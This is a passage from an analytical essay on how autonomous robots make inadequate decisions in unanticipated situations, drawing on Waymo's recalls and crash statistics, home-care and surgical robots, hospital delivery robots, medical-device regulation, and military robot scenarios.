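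Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stopped its cars from putting this courtesy ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, but the violations continued. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been signalling for nearly a minute, according to the Austin school police chief quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that this was the company's 20th citation in Austin since the start of the school year. The recall filing links only 12 citations to the fault, so Waymo had not traced at least eight of Austin's 20 to it.

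In a case from 12 January 2026, the car acted on a wrong answer from a remote worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

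In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

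### Floods, roadworks and police

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where they ran while it worked on a permanent remedy.

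The filing doesn't explain why the software continued. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, and stopping on a fast road can cause a crash, so the designers may have been trying to avoid needless stops.

The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April when cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way. According to the filing, this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June, Waymo updated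 the software so that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be in one. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

By the autumn, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A Waymo car also tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car moved onto the shoulder, which the police then blocked too. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

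On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, over incidents involving closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the software, so it was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

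A second recall filed that day, also for 4,488 vehicles, followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car pulled out and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The software had apparently dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions before the Tempe crash. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

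### Were these failures unanticipated?

All of these recalls involved things that designers of a driverless taxi would expect, such as school buses, water and roadworks. In most cases, the designers had prepared a response, but it did not suit the car's situation. The last column below is partly inference, because the filings describe the cars' behaviour in more detail than their design.

| Failure | What the designers had provided for | What they apparently had not |
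|---|---|---|
| School buses | Stopping for a bus, and keeping out of its way | The second response overriding the first |
| Flooded road | Detecting water and slowing down | Stopping for deep water on a fast road |
| Construction zones | Roadworks and other freeway hazards | Some ways of marking a closure, and which hazard matters more |
| Rolling roadblock | Overtaking slow vehicles | Police who are slow on purpose |
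| Police hand signals | Obeying an officer | Continuing to obey an officer the car can no longer see |

All of these were unanticipated in the broad sense that Scheutz's argument requires, because the designers had not adequately provided for them. So were the trapped pedestrian in the Cruise crash and the mass of help requests during San Francisco's power cut. The record therefore supports his conclusion, but it gives almost no support to the idea that robots fail because of events nobody could have foreseen.

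A sceptic could also call some of these failures ordinary software faults that have little to do with open worlds. The school-bus fault is the best example, because the car had recognised the bus but had two conflicting responses to it. That could still happen in a town with one bus, one street and a complete list of vehicles. Some of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn may have been similar.

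This objection is partly right. An inadequate decision is evidence for the open-world premise only if the openness of the world helped to cause it. But openness may help explain why Waymo's testing missed the school-bus fault, which appeared only in certain encounters. Nobody can test every combination of bus, traffic, road layout and angle of approach. The rolling roadblock and the hidden officer are stronger cases for Scheutz, because people improvised on the road in ways that changed what a car ought to do.

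In these cases, the cars had detected the bus, the water and the officer, so a better detector of unfamiliar objects would have helped little. The designers needed better rules about which consideration takes priority and how long an instruction lasts.

Driverless taxis also give some reason to doubt that testing an update before release will catch the mistakes it introduces. The feature for avoiding obstruction was in Waymo's cars before August 2025 without causing this behaviour. A change to a different part of the software made it dangerous, and Waymo released that change to its whole fleet.

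### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These failures happened in a fleet that, by the best available figures, crashes much less than human drivers do. Two comparisons support this, one by Waymo itself and one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, which published its comparison in July 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes both.

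| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other results | 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer of the crashes a person would probably report to the police |

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault. In the IIHS study, the overall crash rates per million miles were 1.28 for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

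Waymo built its human baseline from police reports and the distances people drive in the areas where it operates. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* explains that Waymo then adjusted the baseline for the places and types of road its cars use. It also added an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report, because Waymo has to report all of its own. Clubic puts this correction at 32%. Even without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human baseline.

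Other doubts about the comparison are harder to remove. Waymo concedes that it cannot account for every difference between its cars' driving and people's, such as the time of day, and its cars drive where it hardly ever snows. Waymo also states that the comparison leaves out freeways, so it cannot show whether the cars are safer than people there, and problems on freeways led to two of the recalls.

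Empty cars may also lower Waymo's injury rate, because they have nobody inside who could be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. That measure depends much less on how many people were on board, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

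Some critics cited by Infobae object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, who may have an old car or be looking at a phone. Because Waymo's cars are new and heavily equipped, the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging Waymo's software, but it matters less to pedestrians, who share the road with average drivers.

The IIHS study is the better evidence because Waymo did not carry it out. It covers less than a fifth as many miles, and all of them predate the recalls for buses, floods and roadworks, so it can't confirm Waymo's latest percentages. It also found one exception, in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the results showed that these cars were safer than people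 at a limited scale, but warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Neither comparison is enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, which fits Kalra and Paddock's calculation that even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to provide enough evidence.

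### Why fewer crashes and odd failures can both be true

An average crash rate depends mostly on common situations. El Español reports that Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and that human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. That difference accounts for nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. A computer has a large advantage at intersections because it never looks at a phone or gets drunk, and a car crosses thousands of intersections for each time it meets an officer directing traffic by hand.

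A fleet could therefore be much worse than people in odd situations and still be far safer overall. Waymo's figures work out to 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers and 67 for its cars. If two of the human crashes happened in odd situations, and Waymo's cars had ten times as many there, the cars would have 20 crashes in odd situations and 47 in ordinary ones, where human drivers would have 375. The cars' total would still be 82% lower. This split is invented, but it is consistent with the published totals.

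Many bad decisions also don't appear in crash statistics. Austin's 20 school bus citations came from a few months in late 2025. Even spread over all 21 million miles that Waymo had driven in the city by June 2026, they amount to almost one per million miles, more than the whole fleet's rate of injury crashes. Waymo reported no injuries in these incidents, so they added nothing to that rate. They illustrate a complaint by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that companies can use overall safety figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

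### Why recalls do not give a failure rate

Recalls per mile driven are a very poor measure of how often driverless taxis make inadequate decisions, because a recall is a legal decision about a defect and may follow one event or many. The flood filing describes one car, and the filing on construction zones describes 13.

The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor measure of how often these failures happen. The filings on buses, floods and roadworks each give an estimate that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, which means only that they all ran the affected software. Almost none of the 3,791 cars in the flood recall had driven into a flood.

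No one knows how many failures went unrecorded, either. NHTSA considered it highly likely that other Waymo cars had passed school buses before the Atlanta video, based on discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage, which was growing by two million miles a week. The bus in the January case had cameras to film passing drivers, but no one is watching most floods and traffic cones. A hazard with good cameras will therefore seem to cause more failures than an equally troublesome one without them.

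Even with a full count of failures, we would need to divide by the number of times the cars met the hazard to get a failure rate. Twenty illegal passes of stopped school buses would be a terrible record in 100 encounters but a very good one in 100,000. Recalls are evidence that *r*, the chance of choosing badly about something unanticipated, is above zero, but we can't estimate its size from them.

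Waymo's fleet has also grown. The recall for chains and gates covered 1,212 vehicles, and the two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488. The same failure rate per mile would therefore now produce several times as many incidents. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May, and eleven entered closed lanes in the autumn. Without the freeway miles for each period, we can't tell whether the June update helped.

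Federal crash reports don't show how often driverless taxis make inadequate decisions in unfamiliar situations. Waymo's cars were involved in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae, but any physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property counts as a crash under the reporting rules. Many of these contacts probably have nothing to do with an unfamiliar situation. The reports also leave out bad decisions that involve no contact, such as driving past a school bus when the car should have stopped.

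### Human drivers also decide badly

Five human drivers and one Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Four of the human drivers passed it before the Waymo car moved. A reader could reasonably object that a warning about robots making inadequate decisions means little if the people they replace do worse.

This does not refute Scheutz's conclusion, because he did not claim that robots decide worse than people. A robot that passes a stopped school bus has made a bad decision even if many human drivers do the same. But it is a strong argument against keeping robots off the road. If driverless taxis really cut injury crashes by anything like 80%, a city that banned them over a few bizarre failures would probably have more injuries.

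The average doesn't show who bears the risk. Schoolchildren and road workers gain little from a fall in crashes at intersections if the cars are more dangerous near buses and cones. Waymo's figures show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is reassuring for people on foot in general. But the comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't measure the risk to people who repair them.

Robots that share software also tend to make the same mistake together, as the seven cars did in the Bay Area on 18 May. People copy each other's mistakes too, and the last human driver to pass the Austin bus was following the Waymo car. But with shared software, a good repair reaches every car within days, faster than any driving school could retrain human drivers. The school-bus update reached every affected car in less than two weeks, but it evidently did not fix the problem completely.

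Crash rates are also a poor measure for Scheutz's purposes, because much of the human rate comes from drunk, drowsy or distracted drivers, who would crash even if nothing unexpected happened. To learn whether robots handle the unanticipated worse than people do, researchers would have to compare the two in unfamiliar situations. Hogan offers one anecdote in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. When he first encountered a rolling roadblock in California, he had no idea what it was, but he saw police cars swerving ahead with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them.

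## Healthcare robots

The unexpected events a healthcare robot faces often come from the person it looks after, whereas those a driverless taxi faces usually come from its surroundings, such as a flood or a police roadblock. A patient's condition can change overnight. She may also want something the designers didn't plan for, or grow fond of a robot they meant only as a tool.

### A patient in pain and a failed connection

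Scheutz imagines a robot that cares for a largely immobile patient at home. It prepares her food, feeds her, makes sure she takes her medicine and alerts a remote supervisor if her health deteriorates. One of its goals is to minimize her pain, but it must consult the supervisor before giving her any medication. One morning, after a very bad night, she is in excruciating pain. The robot detects this from her face and offers to help her find a more comfortable position. She asks for painkillers instead. The robot tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down.

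The robot has recognised the pain and understood the request, but its consultation rule wrongly assumes that the supervisor can answer. The same fault stops the robot from reporting that her health has deteriorated. She has therefore lost both the check on her medicine and the person most likely to send help.

If the robot withholds the painkillers, the patient suffers until the connection returns, which could take minutes or a day. Giving them to her would only break a rule, because Scheutz stipulates that the robot knows the medicine is appropriate and would have no side effects. Under those assumptions, withholding the painkillers seems clearly worse.

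But the stipulation removes the main reason for the rule. A supervisor checks things the robot may get wrong, such as whether the patient already took a tablet from her bedside drawer, or whether the pain comes from a broken hip that needs an ambulance. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10,000 robots each face this situation once a year, and that the medicine would do serious harm in one case in 1,000. If the robots always give it, they seriously harm ten patients and spare the other 9,990 patients hours of pain. If they always withhold it, all 10,000 suffer. Sensible designers could disagree about which policy is better, especially if the connection usually returns within minutes.

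The designers could also have written a better rule. Doctors already prescribe some medicines "as needed", with a maximum dose and a minimum time between doses. The robot could follow a prescription like this if the supervisor did not answer within ten minutes. It could also have a backup mobile connection and a second person to call. Any of these measures would probably have solved the problem as Scheutz describes it. Lost connections are among the most predictable faults a robot can have, so the case is good evidence that designers leave gaps in their designs, but it does little to show that they can't fill those gaps.

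The better rule would have gaps too, as the delivery robot's repaired rules did. For example, if the pharmacy sent tablets of twice the usual strength, a robot that counted tablets would give a double dose.

Scheutz thinks a human carer's response would depend on how severe the pain was, how much empathy the carer had, and whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders and able to justify this to the supervisor afterwards. This is believable, but it implies that different carers would act differently and that some would leave the patient in pain. It therefore only partly supports his view that robots need a human-like moral competence. A human carer also has advantages that have little to do with morality, such as being able to knock on a neighbour's door.

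### A patient who refuses

Patients also refuse treatment, and a carer then has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. As Sharkey explains, Susan and Michael Anderson and their colleagues gave a program cases in which people had made "ethically correct" decisions, and it inferred a principle that fitted them. The principle was roughly that a carer should challenge a refusal if the patient is not deciding fully autonomously and accepting the refusal would either do some harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

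The Andersons put a related program, EthEl, on a small humanoid robot. The program decides whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to tell an overseer if the patient does not take it. They acknowledged that the system was limited but suggested it could be scaled up to a wider range of decisions.

Unlike a list of cases, a principle like this can cover patients whom the designers never considered. But it applies only to refusals, and Scheutz's patient wants medicine that the robot is not allowed to give. The robot would also need to judge whether a patient's decision was fully autonomous. That is difficult if she is drowsy, frightened or in the early stages of dementia, and her condition may change by the afternoon.

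### An owner who becomes attached

In another of Scheutz's examples, a robot helps a person with limited mobility do daily chores. Its designers intended it only to help with certain physical tasks. Over time, the owner becomes deeply grateful for its help and forms an emotional bond with it. The bond goes only one way, because the robot can't be emotionally available in the way its behaviour suggests.

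When a robot is put to the new use of companion, it is hard to identify the inadequate decision. The robot may do every chore correctly, and its owner may be harmed only by the combined effect of many chores over several years. Perhaps the robot makes a bad choice later, when it recites a cheerful reminder to someone who has just confided in it. But the designers' decision to give it a warm voice may have been more important. If so, the case is a better example of a harm the designers didn't plan for than of a bad decision by a robot.

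The robot also gets no signal that anything is wrong, because its plans succeed. An emotionally attached owner may use it more, which its makers could easily interpret as satisfaction.

Attachment to a robot is not necessarily harmful. People love their pets, and some lonely people may be better off with a one-way affectionate relationship than with none. Attachment is more clearly harmful if the owner stops seeing friends, or if the manufacturer closes and the robot stops working. Scheutz does not estimate how often either happens.

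Designers have had warning of the dangers of emotional bonds with robots since 2012, when Scheutz published a chapter about them. Sharkey observes that robots increasingly look and behave in ways that create an illusion of understanding, and designers could counter this by making them less expressive. But Malle and Scheutz thought people might accept a robot only if it expressed concern, so the manner that makes a patient comfortable with a robot carer could also encourage her to become too attached to it.

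### Where help is closest

The three main settings for healthcare robots differ in how open they are and in how quickly a person can step in:

| Setting | Who controls the surroundings | What tends to vary | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre | The surgical team | Anatomy, bleeding, equipment | A surgeon, immediately |
| Hospital corridor | The hospital, partly | People, beds and trolleys in the way | Staff nearby, if they are free |
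| Private home | The patient and family | The patient's health and wishes, visitors, furniture | Often nobody in the building |

An operating theatre is the least open of these settings, partly because a patient under anaesthetic makes no requests, and it has the most expert help on hand. A robot in a private home is likely to encounter more things its designers did not plan for, with nobody there to correct it.

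### Autonomous surgery

For our purposes, most surgical robots in use today make no decisions. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, says that a surgeon usually controls the robotic arms in soft-tissue operations from a console near the operating table. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that most commercial systems are still at Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy.

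Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that a robot in a laboratory carried out part of a gallbladder removal, the 17 steps of clipping and cutting, on eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. It succeeded every time. The gallbladders had already been removed from the animals, and the robot had not been trained on any of them.

The system uses two neural networks. The first takes recent camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder. The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Every three seconds, the first network also predicts whether something needs correcting. If so, it replaces the main instruction with a corrective one, such as to move the right gripper away.

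The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), gives examples of the robot correcting itself. When the clip applier aimed at both tubes instead of one, the first network redirected it. The network also corrected a clip applier that had overshot its target and a gripper that had missed the gallbladder.

The robot learned these corrections from people who deliberately put it into bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. The designers therefore had to anticipate the types of mistake. The approach is still sensible, because a robot can make the same mistake in many slightly different positions and one type of correction may suit them all.

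The researchers ran a better test of unanticipated conditions when they used red dye to simulate blood. The robot had not been trained on tissue that looked like this, but it still performed well. It also succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. However, dye only changes how tissue looks. Real bleeding can get worse, hide the tube the robot is about to cut, and require the robot to stop what it is doing and close a blood vessel.

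*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* points out that a surgeon must also deal with tissue that moves as the patient breathes. In the experiments, people loaded new clips and changed the robot's tools, which is normally a nurse's job. The first network chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction, out of 18 types, only 70% of the time. The robot could evidently recover from a wrong correction, probably because the network made a new prediction three seconds later, but a new prediction would not help after the robot had cut the wrong tube.

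In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Being slower is a minor inadequacy if the patient is otherwise unharmed.

Eight successes are also too few to show that failure is rare. The 95% upper limit on the robot's failure rate is 31%, by the same calculation as for failure-free miles. Reliability is harder to achieve in long procedures, according to the project's website. A robot that succeeds at each of 17 steps 99% of the time will complete all 17 only about 84% of the time, assuming that the steps are independent and it can't recover from a failure.

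#### Operations on live animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a different robot on live rabbits. The robot learned how to remove an appendix by training on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four rabbits with hand-held instruments. It then operated on four other rabbits with a live electrical cutting tool and completed three of the operations.

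The surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. A neural network was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope (the camera inside the body) used in these operations. Endoscopes are ordinary surgical equipment, so the failure suggests that even a controlled setting like an operating theatre can differ too much from the training conditions for a network to work.

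The designers had also assumed that the phases occur in a fixed order, so the network's estimate of the phase could only move forward. The phases do occur in that order when an operation goes well. But if the appendix slipped out of the gripper after the robot had lifted it, the robot would need to go back a phase, and the software would not let the network indicate this. The surgeon could compensate by using their control over the phase.

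Yee and colleagues also restricted the cutting tool so that it could switch on only after several checks, including two consecutive requests from the software and a safety switch controlled by the operator. These checks don't require the designers to foresee why the software might cut at the wrong time. But they can't catch every mistake, because software that has misread the scene may make the same wrong request twice.

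Axel Krieger, a researcher on the gallbladder experiments, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could always take over. This is a much better fallback than the home-care robot has. But the surgeon has to notice the problem before the robot makes an irreversible cut. The Tempe crash shows the risk of relying on someone to watch a machine that seldom needs help. A surgeon who performs fewer operations by hand may also become less skilled at taking over.

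### Hospital corridors

Robots in hospital corridors mainly move things. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager and Horvitz, 2015) compares managing a hospital's supplies to running an Amazon warehouse and suggests that the hospital may be more complicated. Hospital robots also have to work in highly dynamic, unstructured surroundings full of people.

A delivery robot can cause harm without touching anyone, by failing to deliver supplies. Hager and Horvitz cite infection research that found staff sometimes lacked the gowns, gloves or soap needed to keep a procedure sterile. If a gown was missing and time was short, a worker was as likely as not to attend to the patient without one. If a robot carrying gowns turned back at a blocked corridor, it could therefore contribute to an infection, even though stopping was the safest action in the corridor itself.

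Healthcare robots are already in commercial use. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that a Florida hospital uses them to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, and that an Indiana health network has extended its specimen robots to an outpatient building. A medical assistant there used to walk to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day, which took at least 90 minutes in total.

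In September 2026, NEURA Robotics introduced a robot that moves empty hospital beds. The company projects that each one could return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care. Restricting the robot to empty beds is useful because a bad decision can't injure a patient in the bed, though it could still injure someone in the corridor.

Staff hours saved measure how useful a robot is, and a projection from the company that leases the robot is weak evidence even of that. To learn how well these robots handle unanticipated things, we would need to know how many times per 1,000 trips a person had to rescue one, and why. A robot that made 15 trips a day and needed rescuing once every 100 trips would need it about once a week. Staff might hardly mind, unless the robot was carrying something urgent, such as a blood sample.

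We would also need to know how often the help came from a remote operator. A robot that somebody steers around every blocked corridor can make as many deliveries as one that finds its own way, so we can't judge from deliveries alone how well a robot makes decisions by itself. There seems to be no public record of hospital robots' mistakes comparable to the recall filings for driverless taxis, so it is unclear how often the robots fail or how much of their work remote operators do.

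### Private homes

There is even less public evidence about care robots in private homes, though there is demand for home care. Hager and Horvitz cite a 2010 poll in which more than 75% of Americans said they would choose home care for a loved one over a nursing home or similar facility.

One difficult test proposed for home robots is clearing the airway of someone too weak to cough or swallow normally. The robot would have to listen and watch continually for breathing difficulties, then suction the airway gently at the right time. It would also have to understand the patient's wishes, perhaps from a slight nod or eye movement.

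A robot that suctions a patient's airway can't always avoid harm by stopping. If the patient makes a sound the robot has never encountered and it does nothing, she may be unable to breathe. If it suctions her when it shouldn't, it may injure her or override her refusal. Asking the patient may take too long, and calling a remote supervisor depends on a connection. Someone trained to help would therefore have to be nearby, at least until the robot had a good record with many different patients, and needing that person would remove some of the benefit of having a robot.

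Most home tasks are less dangerous than giving medicine or helping someone breathe. A robot that can't identify something on the kitchen floor can usually wait, and its owner may only have to eat lunch late. Designers could therefore start with chores and leave the medical tasks to people. Chores can also cause harm, as in the attachment case, but few people would consider its risks comparable to those of a blocked airway.

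### What medical-device rules require

Regulators have long accepted that makers of medical devices can't foresee everything. Their rules require makers to try to anticipate problems before a device goes on sale and to report any that arise afterwards.

A manufacturer must state a device's intended use, and regulators then judge whether the device is safe and effective for that use. The intended use is somewhat like an operational design domain. For example, regulators might approve a surgical robot to help remove gallbladders in adults but not in children.

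Intended use also determines whether a robot counts as a medical device. A robot that decides when to give painkillers almost certainly would, but one that carries linen or tidies a kitchen may not. The robot in Scheutz's attachment case might not be covered by these rules, even though its owner is disabled and depends on it.

Makers must also consider foreseeable misuse. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines this as use that the maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a tired patient might lean on a delivery robot and fall. If the robot counts as a medical device, its maker can't dismiss the fall because the manual forbids leaning. Makers must consider foreseeable faults too, so a risk assessment of the home-care robot should have included a lost connection.

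This covers much of what Scheutz's argument calls unanticipated, though a maker may still judge a predictable case too unlikely to matter.

Regulators depend on reports for the remaining cases. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties as well. The FDA can then demand changes, and the manufacturer can recall the device.

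Software changes that makers want to make in response to what they learn generally need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes what the maker expects to change and how it will test the result. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a separate application for each.

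This kind of plan suits a surgical robot that needs retraining for a new endoscope, but works less well for a home robot that learns continuously from one patient, because the maker would have to predict the limits of what the robot might learn. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that existing regulatory frameworks were not designed for autonomous systems that continuously adapt. The rules make it harder for a robot to change without anybody checking, which reduces the danger Scheutz saw in learning, but a patient may have to wait longer for a repair.

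### What adverse-event reports can show

Surgeons used the da Vinci surgical robot in about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to Yee and colleagues. In an ordinary da Vinci operation, the surgeon chooses the movements. If an instrument cuts an artery, the cause may be the surgeon's judgement, a broken part or the patient's unusual anatomy, but it probably isn't a decision by the robot. Reports about today's surgical robots are therefore poor evidence of bad autonomous decisions.

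The reports are still useful for finding broken instruments, electrical faults and software that freezes. Several similar reports can alert a regulator to an unexpected hazard. Engineers who design more autonomous robots can use the reports to learn which parts fail and how surgeons respond.

These reports are much less useful for estimating how often something goes wrong. They share the weaknesses of recalls as a measure of failure rates, and people also report some events more than once. A report also does not establish that the device caused the injury.

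Even reports about fully autonomous robots would miss many inadequate decisions. If the home-care robot left its patient in pain for six hours, the maker might not have to report it, because temporary pain usually does not meet the legal definition of a serious injury. The maker also might not classify the event as a malfunction, because the robot would have followed its instructions. A patient's attachment to a robot would be even less likely to appear in the reports.

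A surgical robot's most informative mistakes could go unrecorded because an alert surgeon prevents them from causing harm. If a robot starts to clip the wrong tube and the surgeon stops it in time, the patient is unharmed and the hospital may not have to report anything, even though the robot made a serious mistake. To measure such mistakes, hospitals would have to record every time a surgeon took over, what the robot was about to do and what its software had detected.

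## Military robots

Military robots face enemies who have every reason to make them fail, a problem care robots rarely have with patients. In the foreword to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018), Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's chief defence scientist, asked whether robots were still so rare because they could not deal with unpredictable, open environments. He added that for the military, those environments are also contested.

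Attackers can surprise any robot, but in war they also undermine the earlier calculation, which was based on a robot meeting strange things at random. Suppose a sentry robot mishandles one scene in a million, such as a person crawling under a wet blanket. It might not meet that scene by chance for years, but an opponent who discovers the weakness can stage the scene every night until engineers fix the robot.

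An opponent may also want the robot to stop, and can jam its radio link so that the robot can't ask for help. If the robot is armed, an inadequate decision can result in the unlawful killing of a civilian or a surrendering soldier.

### A man steps into the road

*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a convoy carrying supplies from Kuwait into Iraq. In each segment, four or five driverless trucks follow a truck with a human driver. Insurgents along the route are known to cut into convoys, force them to stop and ambush them, so the trucks should stop only in an emergency. In a small town, a young man steps out between the trucks. He may be part of an ambush or just crossing the road, and there are only a couple of seconds to decide.

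Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ambush kills five people and driving on kills whoever is in the road. If one in 1,000 people in the road is bait, stopping leads to an average of 0.005 deaths, while driving on almost always kills an innocent person. But if attackers learn that the trucks always stop, they will send more people into the road as bait. Once one in four is bait, stopping leads to an average of 1.25 deaths, and driving on kills an average of 0.75 innocent people. If the trucks then switch to driving on, the trick no longer works, attackers stop using it, and nearly everyone the trucks hit is innocent.

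No fixed rule stays best, because the opponent responds to it. The law also limits which rules are acceptable. As St Amant and colleagues explain, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and soldiers must take feasible precautions to reduce it. Driving more slowly in towns might be one such precaution, though it would also make the trucks easier to attack.

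### The wounded aboard and the soldiers left behind

In Scheutz's military example, a robotic transport vehicle is carrying people who need medical attention when missing soldiers call it from behind enemy lines. It decides not to risk going back for them. At best this causes anguish, and at worst the soldiers die.

Refusing to go back for stranded soldiers causes harm, but it may still be the right decision. Suppose the vehicle carries four wounded people and two soldiers are stranded behind it. Each wounded person has a 90% chance of surviving if the vehicle drives straight to hospital and 70% if it rescues the soldiers first. Each soldier has a 20% chance of surviving if left behind and 90% if rescued. If the enemy stops the vehicle during the rescue, all six die. Driving straight to hospital saves 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.0 people on average. If *s* is the chance of getting through, going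 back saves *s* × (4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9) = 4.6*s*. The rescue is better only if *s* is above 87%.

The vehicle could take a detour to find out how strong the enemy is, but Scheutz points out that this also puts the wounded at risk. Suppose the enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and *s* is 95% if it is weak and 30% if it is strong. If the vehicle knew which, it would go back only when the enemy was weak, and the average number of survivors would rise from 4.0 to about 4.2. A detour with more than about a 5% chance of killing everyone aboard would outweigh that gain.

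These numbers would be hard to obtain in any emergency, and here an enemy is trying to falsify them. Enemy soldiers who want to capture the vehicle will try to look weak, and they may have made the call themselves on a captured radio.

Designers of a military ambulance would certainly expect calls for rescue, so they would fail to anticipate only a narrow range of situations, such as a second call when the vehicle is already loaded. Since the soldiers were able to contact the vehicle, it may be able to ask a commander what to do. If jamming prevents this, it will have to rely on its own judgement or on priorities set before it left.

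### The robot carrying medicine

Scheutz later led a project on moral decisions by robots for the US Office of Naval Research, with researchers from Tufts, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. GCN's *Can we delegate moral decisions to robots?* describes one of the project's scenarios. An Army robot taking urgently needed medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and has to decide whether to drop its cargo and carry the soldier instead.

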